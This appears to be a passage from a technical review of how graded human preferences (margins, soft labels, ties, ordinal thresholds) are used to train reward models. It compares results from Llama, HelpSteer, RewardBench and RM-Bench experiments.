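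| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Nearly all the gain comes from adding a middle level. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the scales differed by half a point or less, about as much as results varied between runs.

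The experiment provides little evidence about human grades, however, because the assumption holds by construction. Liu and colleagues drew each label so that its average would equal the teacher model's probability. They also divided the teacher's score gaps by 20/3 before converting them, because the raw gaps gave probabilities crowded near 1. They chose the divisor so that most pairs would show only slight agreement, around 60–70%, which they thought realistic. Binary labels drawn from such probabilities contradict the teacher about a third of the time, so they are a weak baseline. The results are good evidence that a small model learns more from a strong model's probabilities than from binary labels drawn from them.

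### Ties as labels of one half

In the scaled loss, a tie has a weight of zero and so has no effect on training. As a soft label, a tie is 0.5, which trains the model to give the two responses equal scores. Liu and colleagues prefer this to the Rao-Kupper model of ties because it needs no threshold and because a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people will call a tie. However, it underestimates the gap in the earlier example, where the real gap is 0.76. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 0.60, which is still much closer than the 1.10 obtained by discarding ties.

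One experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties from none to all. With only ties, both models collapsed, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. With 25–75% ties, accuracy on familiar pairs was 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than with none. On RewardBench, some results improved and others worsened, so the evidence that ties improve ranking is weak.

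Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured log-loss against the teacher's probabilities, where always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Without ties, the loss was 1.04 for the Llama model and 6.48 for the Gemma model, both worse than that baseline. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Ties stop a model from pushing the scores of every pair far apart.

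### Where the assumption fails

Liu and colleagues say that their assumption is no stricter than the one behind binary labels. This claim seems too generous. A binary label meets the assumption automatically if the rater is a random member of the population and reports a personal choice, but a graded label meets it only if the numbers attached to the grades are right. For personal opinions, they usually won't be. If 75% of people prefer A, everyone rates their own favourite "slightly better", and that grade counts as 75%, the average label is 62.5%. For the average to reach 75%, the raters who prefer B would have to report that A is slightly better.

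The same shrinkage appears under the noisy-score interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1.10, so that 75% of raters prefer the better one, and each rater perceives the gap with logistic noise. Raters say "much better" (0.95) if the perceived gap is above 1 and "slightly better" (0.75) if it is smaller. The average label is then 71% instead of 75%, and the fitted gap is 0.89 instead of 1.10. Other cut-offs and soft labels change the size of the error but not its direction, because replacing 0 and 1 with softer labels moves more weight from the majority to the minority than the other way.

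Liu and colleagues propose rewriting the raters' instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would fix the arithmetic, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether raters can do that.

Existing instructions define grades by how the responses differ rather than by the probability that a rater would prefer one. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of taste. The guidelines also told raters to prefer the shorter of two responses that were otherwise tied. Raters who follow that rule will all pick the shorter response and call it slightly better, so they agree 100% of the time, but the soft label gives that response only a 75% chance of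 being preferred.

Actual agreement among raters seems to carry more information than one person's grade. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on a dataset in which four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. The method trains the model to give wider reward gaps to stronger preferences, using only the order of the strengths. When the strength came from the agreement among all four raters, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose by 3.0 points over the plain loss. When it came from a single rater's "slight" or "clear", the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agreement score draws on four judgements, and a third of the comparisons in the single-rater version had no partner of different strength to be ranked against.

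### Margin matching

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, start from a numerical difference in quality instead of a verbal grade. If the better response is $m$ points better, the soft label is

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a one-point difference becomes a label of 62% and a four-point difference a label of 88%. The gap at which the loss is lowest is simply $\gamma m$, so the method trains the score gap to be proportional to the difference in quality. Despite the name, this is not a margin in the Llama 2 sense, because the loss penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow.

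The constant $\gamma$ acts as the inverse of the raters' noise scale, so a larger value means people pick the better response more reliably. Kim and colleagues tuned it for accuracy on validation data. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a value tuned this way may not reflect how often people agree.

The experiments used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10, and SHP, a collection of Reddit answers scored by positive votes minus negative votes. Neither dataset contains grades from raters who compared two responses side by side. Most of the experiments applied the soft labels to DPO and tested the resulting assistants on MT-bench, a set of chat questions on which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. When a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters was trained on UltraFeedback, margin matching scored 7.53 and plain DPO scored 7.40. On the noisier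 Reddit data, margin matching scored 7.23, while plain DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 to 6.49.

Kim and colleagues tested whether softer targets alone could explain some of that gain by subtracting the same amount, 0.1 or 0.2, from every target on UltraFeedback. Both versions scored 7.12, below plain DPO. Leaving out the pairs with small differences in quality didn't help either, with scores between 6.93 and 7.07. So in this case the gain came from adjusting each target to the difference in quality within its pair. The Llama 2 experiment lacked this kind of control.

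Margin matching also improved separate reward models, though less evenly. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 73.3% to 74.6% for one with 7 billion, but the larger model lost 6 points on reasoning. The difference was clearest in best-of-N sampling, where the quality of the selected answers kept rising with margin matching, while with ordinary reward models it peaked at 64 candidates and, for the smaller model, dipped slightly at 256.

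## A grade as an ordered category with learned boundaries

Margins, weights and soft labels all require someone to choose a number for each grade before training starts, but the ordered-category account does not. It treats the difference a rater perceives between two responses as a point on a line, divided by boundaries called thresholds into intervals for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Raters supply only the grades, and the developer estimates the thresholds from the data together with the scores.

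### Grades for typewriter ribbons

McCullagh (1980) gave the general model for outcomes that have an order but no measured distances between them, such as satisfaction rated low, medium or high. The model assumes a hidden continuous quantity, which thresholds divide into categories. Anything that raises this quantity multiplies the odds of landing above each threshold by the same factor. One number therefore describes the effect, and nobody has to decide how far apart the categories are.

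In 1992 Agresti applied this model to graded comparisons. His main example came from a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. They could express a strong, moderate or mild preference for either ribbon, or no preference, which makes seven grades. The fitted thresholds lay 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 from zero on each side, so the interval for a mild preference was 0.46 wide and the interval for a moderate one was 1.57 wide. The best and worst ribbons had fitted scores 1.9 apart. For that pair, the model predicts 11.6 strong and 11.0 moderate preferences for the better ribbon, and the actual counts were 12 and 13.

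The uneven stretches don't rule out the codes 1, 2 and 3, because Agresti also fitted a model with equal steps, and it matched the ribbon data just as well. In that model, if the odds of a mild preference for the better ribbon over a mild preference for the worse one are 3.4 to 1, the odds are 3.4 squared to 1 for moderate preferences and 3.4 cubed to 1 for strong ones. Letting the steps vary did not improve the fit. Three hundred comparisons were too few to show which model was right.

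With two grades, both models reduce to Bradley-Terry. With three, the threshold model becomes the Rao-Kupper model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that the equal-steps model with three grades becomes a different model of ties, which Davidson published in 1970.

### The probability of each grade

Afsharrad and colleagues applied the threshold model to reward modelling in March 2026. They call their work the first principled framework for graded preference data, but they do not cite Agresti's paper, which has the same seven grades and essentially the same formula. Their work is new in using a language model with seven or eight billion parameters to produce the scores and in training it together with the thresholds.

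Let positive grades mean that A is better (HelpSteer's codes run the other way), and let $s$ be A's score minus B's. Six thresholds, $\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, divide the line into seven stretches. There is no $\zeta_0$, because grade 0 occupies the stretch between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$. The rater perceives $s$ plus logistic noise and reports the stretch in which the total lands. The total falls below a threshold $\zeta$ with probability $\sigma(\zeta - s)$, so a grade whose stretch runs from $l$ to $u$ has probability

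$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(u - s) - \sigma(l - s)$$

Take thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and a gap of 1 in A's favour.

| Grade | Stretch | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| +3, A much better | above 3 | 0.119 |
| +2, A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.258 |
| +1, A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
| 0, no preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| −1, B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| −2, B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.058 |
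| −3, B much better | below −3 | 0.018 |

The probabilities sum to one, which they do not under the margin loss. They also imply that stronger verdicts are more reliable, which Wang and colleagues had to assume when they defended their scaled loss. The odds that a verdict favors A rather than B are 6.6 to 1 for "much better", 4.5 to 1 for "better" and 2.3 to 1 for "slightly better".

Afsharrad and colleagues describe two ways to predict a grade, finding the stretch that contains the gap and picking the grade with the highest probability. They call the two equivalent, but the methods can give different answers. In this example, a gap of 1 lies in the middle of the "slightly better" stretch, but the most probable grade is "better" because its stretch is wider.

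### The likelihood loss

Training can minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater gave. Some algebra splits this loss into three parts:

$$-\ln\sigma(s - l)\;-\;\ln\sigma(u - s)\;-\;\ln\left(1 - e^{-(u-l)}\right)$$

The term $-\ln\sigma(s-l)$ is the margin loss from Llama 2, with the lower threshold as the margin. The term $-\ln\sigma(u-s)$ is its mirror image and penalises a gap that rises above the upper threshold. The remaining term depends only on the distance between the two thresholds. It becomes infinite as they meet, which stops the interval for any grade that raters use from shrinking to zero.

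The ordered-category loss therefore penalizes gaps that are too large, which the margin loss does not. The push on the gap $s$ is $\sigma(l-s) - \sigma(s-u)$, which is zero midway between the thresholds $l$ and $u$. With the thresholds above, a "slightly better" pair settles at a gap of 1.00 if nothing else acts on it, and a "better" pair at 2.25. If a reward model gives a "slightly better" pair a gap of 5, the likelihood loss pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.96, four times as strong as the soft label's. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is an ordinary margin loss with a margin of 3.

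In the running example, with three mild votes for A and one strong vote for B, the pushes balance when

$$3\left[\sigma(0.5-s) - \sigma(s-1.5)\right] = \sigma(s+3)$$

which gives a gap of about 0.29 in A's favour. If the dissenter had said "better", the gap would be 0.39, and with "slightly better" it would be 0.55. So a stronger objection lowers A's lead by a moderate amount. The push from any one vote still cannot exceed 1, and moving the outer thresholds from ±3 to ±5 would change 0.29 only to 0.27.

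These gaps are close to the soft-label results of 0.30 and 0.51. The value of 0.55 is lower than the plain loss's 1.10 because of the thresholds, not because of the same double discount. At a gap of 1.10, 40% of raters should have called A "better" or "much better", and none did, so the gap is probably smaller. This inference depends on the thresholds being accurate. If raters in general said "slightly better" about nearly everything, training would move $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_{-1}$ towards zero and $\zeta_2$ far out, and the fitted gap would approach 1.10 again. A fixed table of soft labels would not adjust to the raters in this way.

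The same formulas work for DPO if $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ supplies the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues set out this version but did not test it.

### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also try a loss with no probability model behind it. Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, treated an ordered label as a set of yes-or-no answers, one for each threshold. "A is slightly better" means that A's lead is above −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 but not above 1.5 or 3. The all-threshold loss adds up one logistic loss for each answer:

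$$\sum_{\text{yes}} -\ln\sigma(s - \zeta_l) \;+\; \sum_{\text{no}} -\ln\sigma(\zeta_l - s)$$

A bad error crosses several thresholds, and the all-threshold loss penalizes each crossing. The formula that Afsharrad and colleagues print for this loss mistakenly places the "slightly better" range below $\zeta_1$, where grade 0 already lies, and puts an upper limit on "much better". Their formula for the grade probabilities does not have this mistake, and the version above follows that formula. If their code contains the mistake, the all-threshold loss was at a disadvantage in their tests.

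The push from the corrected loss equals the rater's grade, coded from −3 to 3, minus the average grade that the probability formula predicts at the current gap. When several raters judge one pair, the fitted gap therefore depends only on the average of their codes, and the thresholds determine only how that average translates into a score gap. In the running example the average is 0, so the gap is zero for any symmetric thresholds, whereas the likelihood loss gives a gap of 0.29. The all-threshold loss thus treats the codes as equally spaced, which an ordinal method is meant to avoid.

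Afsharrad and colleagues left out the simpler immediate-threshold loss because Rennie and Srebro had found it inferior. This loss penalises only the two thresholds next to the grade. Its logistic form is the likelihood loss without the width term, so for any fixed set of thresholds the two losses have the same gradient with respect to the scores.

### Learning the thresholds

The thresholds have to stay in order, or some grade would get a negative probability. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter separately and could easily put two of them in the wrong order. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by learning the steps between thresholds as exponentials, which are always positive:

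$$\zeta_1 = e^{\alpha_1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \zeta_1 + e^{\alpha_2}, \qquad \zeta_3 = \zeta_2 + e^{\alpha_3}$$

Each $\alpha$ can take any value. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 correspond to $\alpha$ values of −0.69, 0 and 0.41. In the symmetric version, the negative thresholds are the same values with the sign reversed. In the free version, the lowest threshold is an ordinary parameter, and the other five are calculated by adding exponentials to it. The learning rate is 0.001 for the thresholds and 0.000001 for the language model's weights.

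Their first theorem shows that the loss has no finite minimum point if some reward model and set of thresholds place the gap of every training pair inside the interval for its grade. Multiplying all scores and thresholds by a constant $c$ greater than 1 then lowers the loss, which approaches zero as $c$ grows, because the rater's noise becomes small relative to the intervals. For example, the grade of a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 1 has a probability of 0.245, which rises to 0.46 if the scores and thresholds double and to 0.99 if they grow tenfold.

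The condition is strong, because a single misplaced pair eventually reverses the effect. If the rater said that B was much better and the gap is 1 in A's favour, the loss is 4.0, and scaling by ten raises it to 40. On HelpSteer2, the model with symmetric thresholds and the likelihood loss matched only 60.2% of its 8,677 training grades exactly. The theorem therefore does not describe the model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained, although a network of that size could perhaps memorise all the grades with enough passes.

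In a run on HelpSteer3 without any restraint, however, the thresholds and scores kept increasing throughout training. This growth doesn't require a perfect fit. Suppose each pair's interval is one unit wide, and 85% of pairs sit in the middle of theirs while the other 15% lie one unit outside. The loss is then lowest when the thresholds and scores are multiplied by about 3.6. If only 1% of pairs are misplaced, the best factor is about 9.2. So as training fits more of the pairs, the best scale rises, and the scores grow with it.

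The remedy is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues write that it ensures a finite best solution. This is true for the thresholds and for the score gaps of the middle grades, which have an upper boundary. But the gaps of "much better" pairs can still grow without limit while the thresholds stay fixed, because the gradient that widens them, $\sigma(\zeta_3 - s)$, never reaches zero. In their plots the scores did settle, with preferred responses between about 0 and 2, so this exception may matter little in practice.

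The penalty reintroduces some of the hand-tuning that the method was meant to remove, although one number is easier to tune than three. The best $\lambda$ in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. Because the penalty pulls thresholds towards zero, their final positions reflect $\lambda$ as well as the raters. Training can also be unsteady. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the thresholds stayed still for long periods and then jumped. The scores became unreliable during the jumps, so the team did not evaluate models saved then. At $\lambda = 1$, the thresholds settled quickly.

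### Symmetric or free thresholds

Under the second theorem, the thresholds must be mirror images, with $\zeta_{-k} = -\zeta_k$, when reversing the sign of the gap mirrors the grades. For example, A must be graded "much better" at a gap of 2 exactly as often as B is at a gap of −2. The proof starts from the outermost grades. The chance of +3 at gap $s$ is $\sigma(s - \zeta_3)$, and the chance of −3 at gap $-s$ is $\sigma(\zeta_{-3} + s)$. If these are equal for every $s$, then $\zeta_{-3} = -\zeta_3$. The matching terms then cancel from the probabilities of the next pair of grades, which gives $\zeta_{-2} = -\zeta_2$, and repeating the step gives $\zeta_{-1} = -\zeta_1$. Agresti derived the same result from the assumption that the order in which a rater sees two items has no effect.

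The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that real raters meet its condition. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest several reasons why they might not, including loss aversion and being more reluctant to endorse strongly than to criticise strongly. These reasons don't seem to apply, because "A is much better than B" is the same verdict whether the rater means to praise A or to criticise B. Which response goes first is also arbitrary, so free thresholds can capture only an effect of position.

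HelpSteer2-Preference shows some sign of a bias towards the second response, which won 41.6% of pairs to the first's 36.5%. Most of the difference was in slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%). Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may favour what they read last. Only the second explanation would make the boundaries asymmetric, since the reward model's scores would reflect a real difference in quality. The responses' separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, 39.3% to 33.9%, which suggests a real difference in quality, but the same raters gave those ratings in the same sitting.

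Agresti suggested a simpler correction than six free thresholds. It adds one parameter that shifts all the thresholds by the same amount, which exactly suits a position effect. A developer can also make the data symmetric by including every pair twice, once in each order. Afsharrad and colleagues compared only symmetric thresholds and six free ones. The symmetric version usually did better on benchmarks, and they infer from this that human preferences are symmetric. But three extra parameters could hardly cause overfitting in a network of seven billion, and every run used the same random seed, so chance or unstable training may explain part of the difference.

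### One set of boundaries and one noise scale

The model assumes that every rater uses the same boundaries on every prompt. This may not hold in HelpSteer3, where the two companies' raters seem to have used the grades differently. Wang and colleagues report that the grades had a standard deviation of 2.04 on general prompts and 1.70 on multilingual ones. If the raters of general prompts simply needed a smaller difference to call a response "better", a model with a single set of thresholds would learn wider score gaps on those prompts. Separate thresholds for each company would add only three parameters in the symmetric version, but they might also absorb real differences between the two companies' prompts.

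The model also fixes the noise scale at one for every prompt. If the noise is twice as large on a matter of taste, with the same gap of 1 and the same thresholds, 27% of raters say that A is much better and 12% say that B is, compared with 12% and 2% in the table above. A model with one noise scale and fixed thresholds cannot produce both distributions, whatever gap it assigns. Khorasani and colleagues let the noise scale vary by prompt, but they use it in a margin loss instead of an ordinal likelihood.

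Assuming that judgements are independent can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Agresti had 53 students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs. When he fitted the equal-steps model as if every judgement were independent, Coke led Classic Coke by 0.26. When he allowed judgements by the same student to be related, the lead fell to 0.18 and the differences among the three drinks were no longer significant. HelpSteer3 also has repeated judgements from the same raters. About 6,400 people rated over 40,000 pairs, giving around 20 judgements each on average.

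Standard goodness-of-fit tests can check such assumptions when the table of counts is not too sparse (Agresti, 1999). The ribbon data had 30 verdicts for each pair, but HelpSteer has one final grade per pair, so a direct test of this kind is impossible.

### Zeros that no rater chose

HelpSteer's grade 0 comes only from averaging the three closest verdicts on a pair. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs whose three verdicts lay more than two codes apart, so the only opposed verdicts that can remain together are −1 and 1. A grade of 0 therefore always means that two raters called one response slightly better and the third called the other slightly better. Any other grade means that all three raters preferred the same response.

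Averaging also alters the remaining grades. A final 1 can come only from verdicts of 1, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 2, and a final 3 only from 3, 3, 3 or 2, 3, 3. Every other combination becomes a 2, including 1, 1, 3, where no rater said "better". The thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues learn therefore reflect both the raters' sense of the words and the averaging procedure, which treats the codes as equally spaced. The noise scale also no longer describes a single rater, since the average of three similar verdicts varies less than one verdict.

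Afsharrad and colleagues evidently kept the pairs graded zero, which Wang and colleagues left out of training. Their 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs add up to 9,125, which is the size of HelpSteer2-Preference with the zeros included and about 2,000 more pairs than Wang and colleagues used.

The model can instead be fitted to each rater's own verdict, with six grades and no zero grade. Symmetry then puts the middle threshold at zero, as in Agresti's model for an even number of grades. "Slightly better" therefore runs from 0 to 1.5. In the running example, with the other thresholds unchanged, each mild vote for A pulls the gap towards 0.75 instead of 1.00, and the fitted gap falls from 0.29 to 0.00.

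## Leaving grades out, and what head-to-head tests show

Margins, weights, soft labels and learned thresholds all use a rater's grade. A developer can instead keep only which response won and train with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

### The case for the winner alone

The plain loss has no numbers to set. In the running example, it gives A a lead of 1.10, which reflects the three-to-one vote. The graded losses put the lead anywhere from 0 to 1.71, depending largely on hand-chosen numbers. Learned thresholds remove part of that choice but add a penalty that needs tuning.

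Leaving grades out also makes datasets easier to combine. Many preference pairs, such as a correct answer paired with an incorrect one, have no grade, so a graded loss needs an invented grade for each. Even where grades exist, two groups of raters may use the grade words differently, as the raters for HelpSteer3 seem to have done. But "A is better" should mean much the same from both groups.

Grades should also matter less as the amount of data grows, because the plain loss can learn how strong a preference is from how consistently raters choose. Suppose a training set has many pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and raters pick the right one 97% of the time. The reward gap for those pairs settles near 3.5 without any grades. If raters split 60 to 40 on pairs that differ only in tone, the gap there settles near 0.4. With few pairs, the reward model estimates these rates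 poorly, so a grade is a useful hint. The argument doesn't hold for preferences that are strong but contested, or slight but unanimous, because the grade then differs from the rate of agreement.

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes the opposing case that a reward model should also learn the "distance" between two responses, because the plain loss treats every pair alike, however much the two responses differ in quality. It also argues that the plain loss is sensitive to noise and generalises poorly. A head-to-head test can check these claims about accuracy.

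### Llama 3 and the models since

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The paper gives no accuracies with and without the margin, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Meta's raters continued to grade their preferences, however, on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained both the reward model and the assistant only on pairs in the top two levels and discarded the rest as too similar. This filter is a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the four votes in the running example were four training pairs, the filter would delete the three mild votes for A and keep the strong vote for B. The reward model would then learn to prefer B, although three of the four raters chose A.

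The filter also limits what Meta's decision implies about grades. With Llama 2's large margins, the two remaining grades would have margins of 3 and 2, which is close to using the same margin for every pair. If Meta compared the losses on filtered data, it learned mostly that a nearly uniform margin adds little on clear-cut pairs.

Llama 3's raters also improved some of the chosen responses by editing them or prompting the model to revise them. Meta then trained on a ranking that put the edited response first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last. Raters had graded only their preference between the original two responses, so Meta would have had to invent another number to set a margin between the edited response and the chosen one.

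Most of the open reward models from 2025 and 2026 examined here use the plain loss. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media besides text, uses it as "standard practice", and *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls training on chosen and rejected responses the canonical formulation. *ToolRM* (2025), for models that call outside software, adds only a term that keeps the scores centred on zero. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses the plain loss on small models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

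NVIDIA has trained reward models both with and without grades in the loss. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss, citing their earlier result, but their results table has no model trained on the new data with the plain or margin loss. Later the same year, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on about 82,000 pairs with the plain loss. Some of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the team used their grades only to remove pairs graded zero. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) switched to a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique before giving a verdict, and had it compare every pair of candidate answers to a prompt.

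### A matched comparison

HelpSteer2-Preference still has the cleanest test of the plain, margin and scaled losses. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss. They also trained a regression model to predict each response's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, using no comparisons. They then trained with each of the three losses again, starting from the regression model.

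They tested every model on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one, Safety covers when to refuse, and Reasoning covers maths and code. The overall score is the average of the four.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
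| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression on ratings | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Regression, then plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Regression, then margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss came first among the three in both rounds, by 1.2 points and then by 0.7. It was the only one that improved on the regression model it started from. Wang and colleagues conclude that a loss should model the strength of a preference. But the margin loss models strength too, and in the first round it only tied with the plain loss. The regression model, which used no comparisons or grades, beat all three first-round models.

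A lead of 1.2 points is about 36 of the 2,985 tasks. The model trained with the plain loss scored highest of the three on Reasoning and lowest on Safety. The plain and margin models tied overall only because the margin model's four-point lead on Safety offset the plain model's leads on Reasoning and Chat-Hard.

Small gaps between the scores may also be due to luck, because of how Wang and colleagues picked their models. For each loss they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the highest score. Each figure in the table is therefore the best of up to twelve, chosen on the test itself, which inflates all the scores but doesn't obviously favour any one loss. When the team later removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, under half a percent of the total, the top score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Wang and colleagues call the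 overlap negligible, so some of that drop is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Keeping the pairs on which raters disagreed widely lowered the score by a full point, nearly as much as switching from the scaled loss to the plain one.

Wang and colleagues also applied the three losses to DPO, where the results were nearly identical. Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. On this test, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly three points either way. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model scored 58.6 with one algorithm and 85.0 with another.

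### RewardBench and its successors

By 2025 Wang and colleagues had abandoned RewardBench, calling it "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. The top models already scored above 95%, and the tasks had flaws. In the maths problems, for example, the correct solutions put the final answer in a typeset box while the incorrect ones put it under a plain heading, so a reward model can identify the correct solution by its formatting.

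GPT-4 also decided which response was better in part of Chat-Hard. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on the Chat-Hard subsets labelled by people, but Skywork-Reward led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Its training data appears to have included pairs judged by GPT-4. A higher RewardBench score can therefore reflect closer agreement with GPT-4's judgments.

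Old benchmarks also risk leaking into training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) left RewardBench out of its tests because the benchmark was older than the language models used in the paper. *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from well-known evaluations.

RM-Bench, which Wang and colleagues adopted instead, removes some clues. For its chat tasks, one strong model writes a response, and the makers insert an error into a copy, sometimes by changing a single word. People then check that the original is correct and the copy is wrong. The benchmark also varies length and formatting. It counts a pair as easy if the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard if the incorrect one is.

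### The ordinal loss against the hand-set ones

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the widest comparison of graded losses. They trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and, separately, on HelpSteer3, using each of six losses, and tested the resulting models on both benchmarks. The table gives the average score in each setting, in percent, with the best in bold. "Symmetric" and "free" are the ordinal likelihood with mirrored and unconstrained thresholds, respectively.

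| Setting | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric | Free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM-Bench** | | | | | | |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | **65.8** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** | 66.6 | 64.8 |
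| HelpSteer3, Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Mean | 62.8 | 62.0 | 59.9 | **63.8** | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| **RewardBench** | | | | | | |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
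| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Mean | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | **78.5** | 75.1 | 75.3 |

The symmetric ordinal loss is best in 7 of the 12 settings, the scaled loss in two, and the margin, soft-label and all-threshold losses in one each. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the symmetric loss beats the hand-set losses by 2–5% on average. The means in the table give leads of 1.0 to 3.9 points on RM-Bench and 1.8 to 4.7 on RewardBench, with soft labels furthest behind on both. The 12 settings are not independent, because they come from six trained models per loss, each tested twice.

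The Mistral and Zephyr rows give a rough check on the noise. Both starting models are instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so a given loss should do about equally well on them, but their scores differ by 2.3 points on average. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, soft labels came last of the six losses on RewardBench with Mistral, at 69.4%, and first with Zephyr, at 80.7%. With a single random seed, the results can't separate the effect of a loss from random variation between runs.

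Their experiment with corrupted labels supports the same conclusion. When they randomly moved every training grade up or down one level and retrained the symmetric model, it scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with clean grades. Corrupting smaller shares of the grades gave scores from 80.8% to 82.9%. They describe this whole range as not meaningfully different from the baseline. By that standard, most of the symmetric loss's leads over the margin and scaled losses are not meaningful either. The result also suggests that small differences in grades barely affect scores on these benchmarks.

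Models with similar average scores on RM-Bench can differ widely on its hard and easy pairs. With Llama on HelpSteer2, the margin and symmetric losses are within a point of each other overall, but the margin model got 36.3% of hard pairs and 90.8% of easy ones, while the symmetric model got 48.7% and 79.8%. Of the 36 models, 34 scored below the 50% expected from guessing on hard pairs, so they tended to pick the longer or more formatted response when it was wrong. Scores on code were close to guessing for almost every loss.

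The main tables leave out plain Bradley-Terry, the natural baseline for any claim that grades help. HelpSteer3 is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2, so plain results on both would also have tested Meta's point about scale. The only direct comparison is in an appendix, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the symmetric model made 282. The symmetric loss has its largest lead over the hand-set losses in this setting, so the comparison probably favors it.

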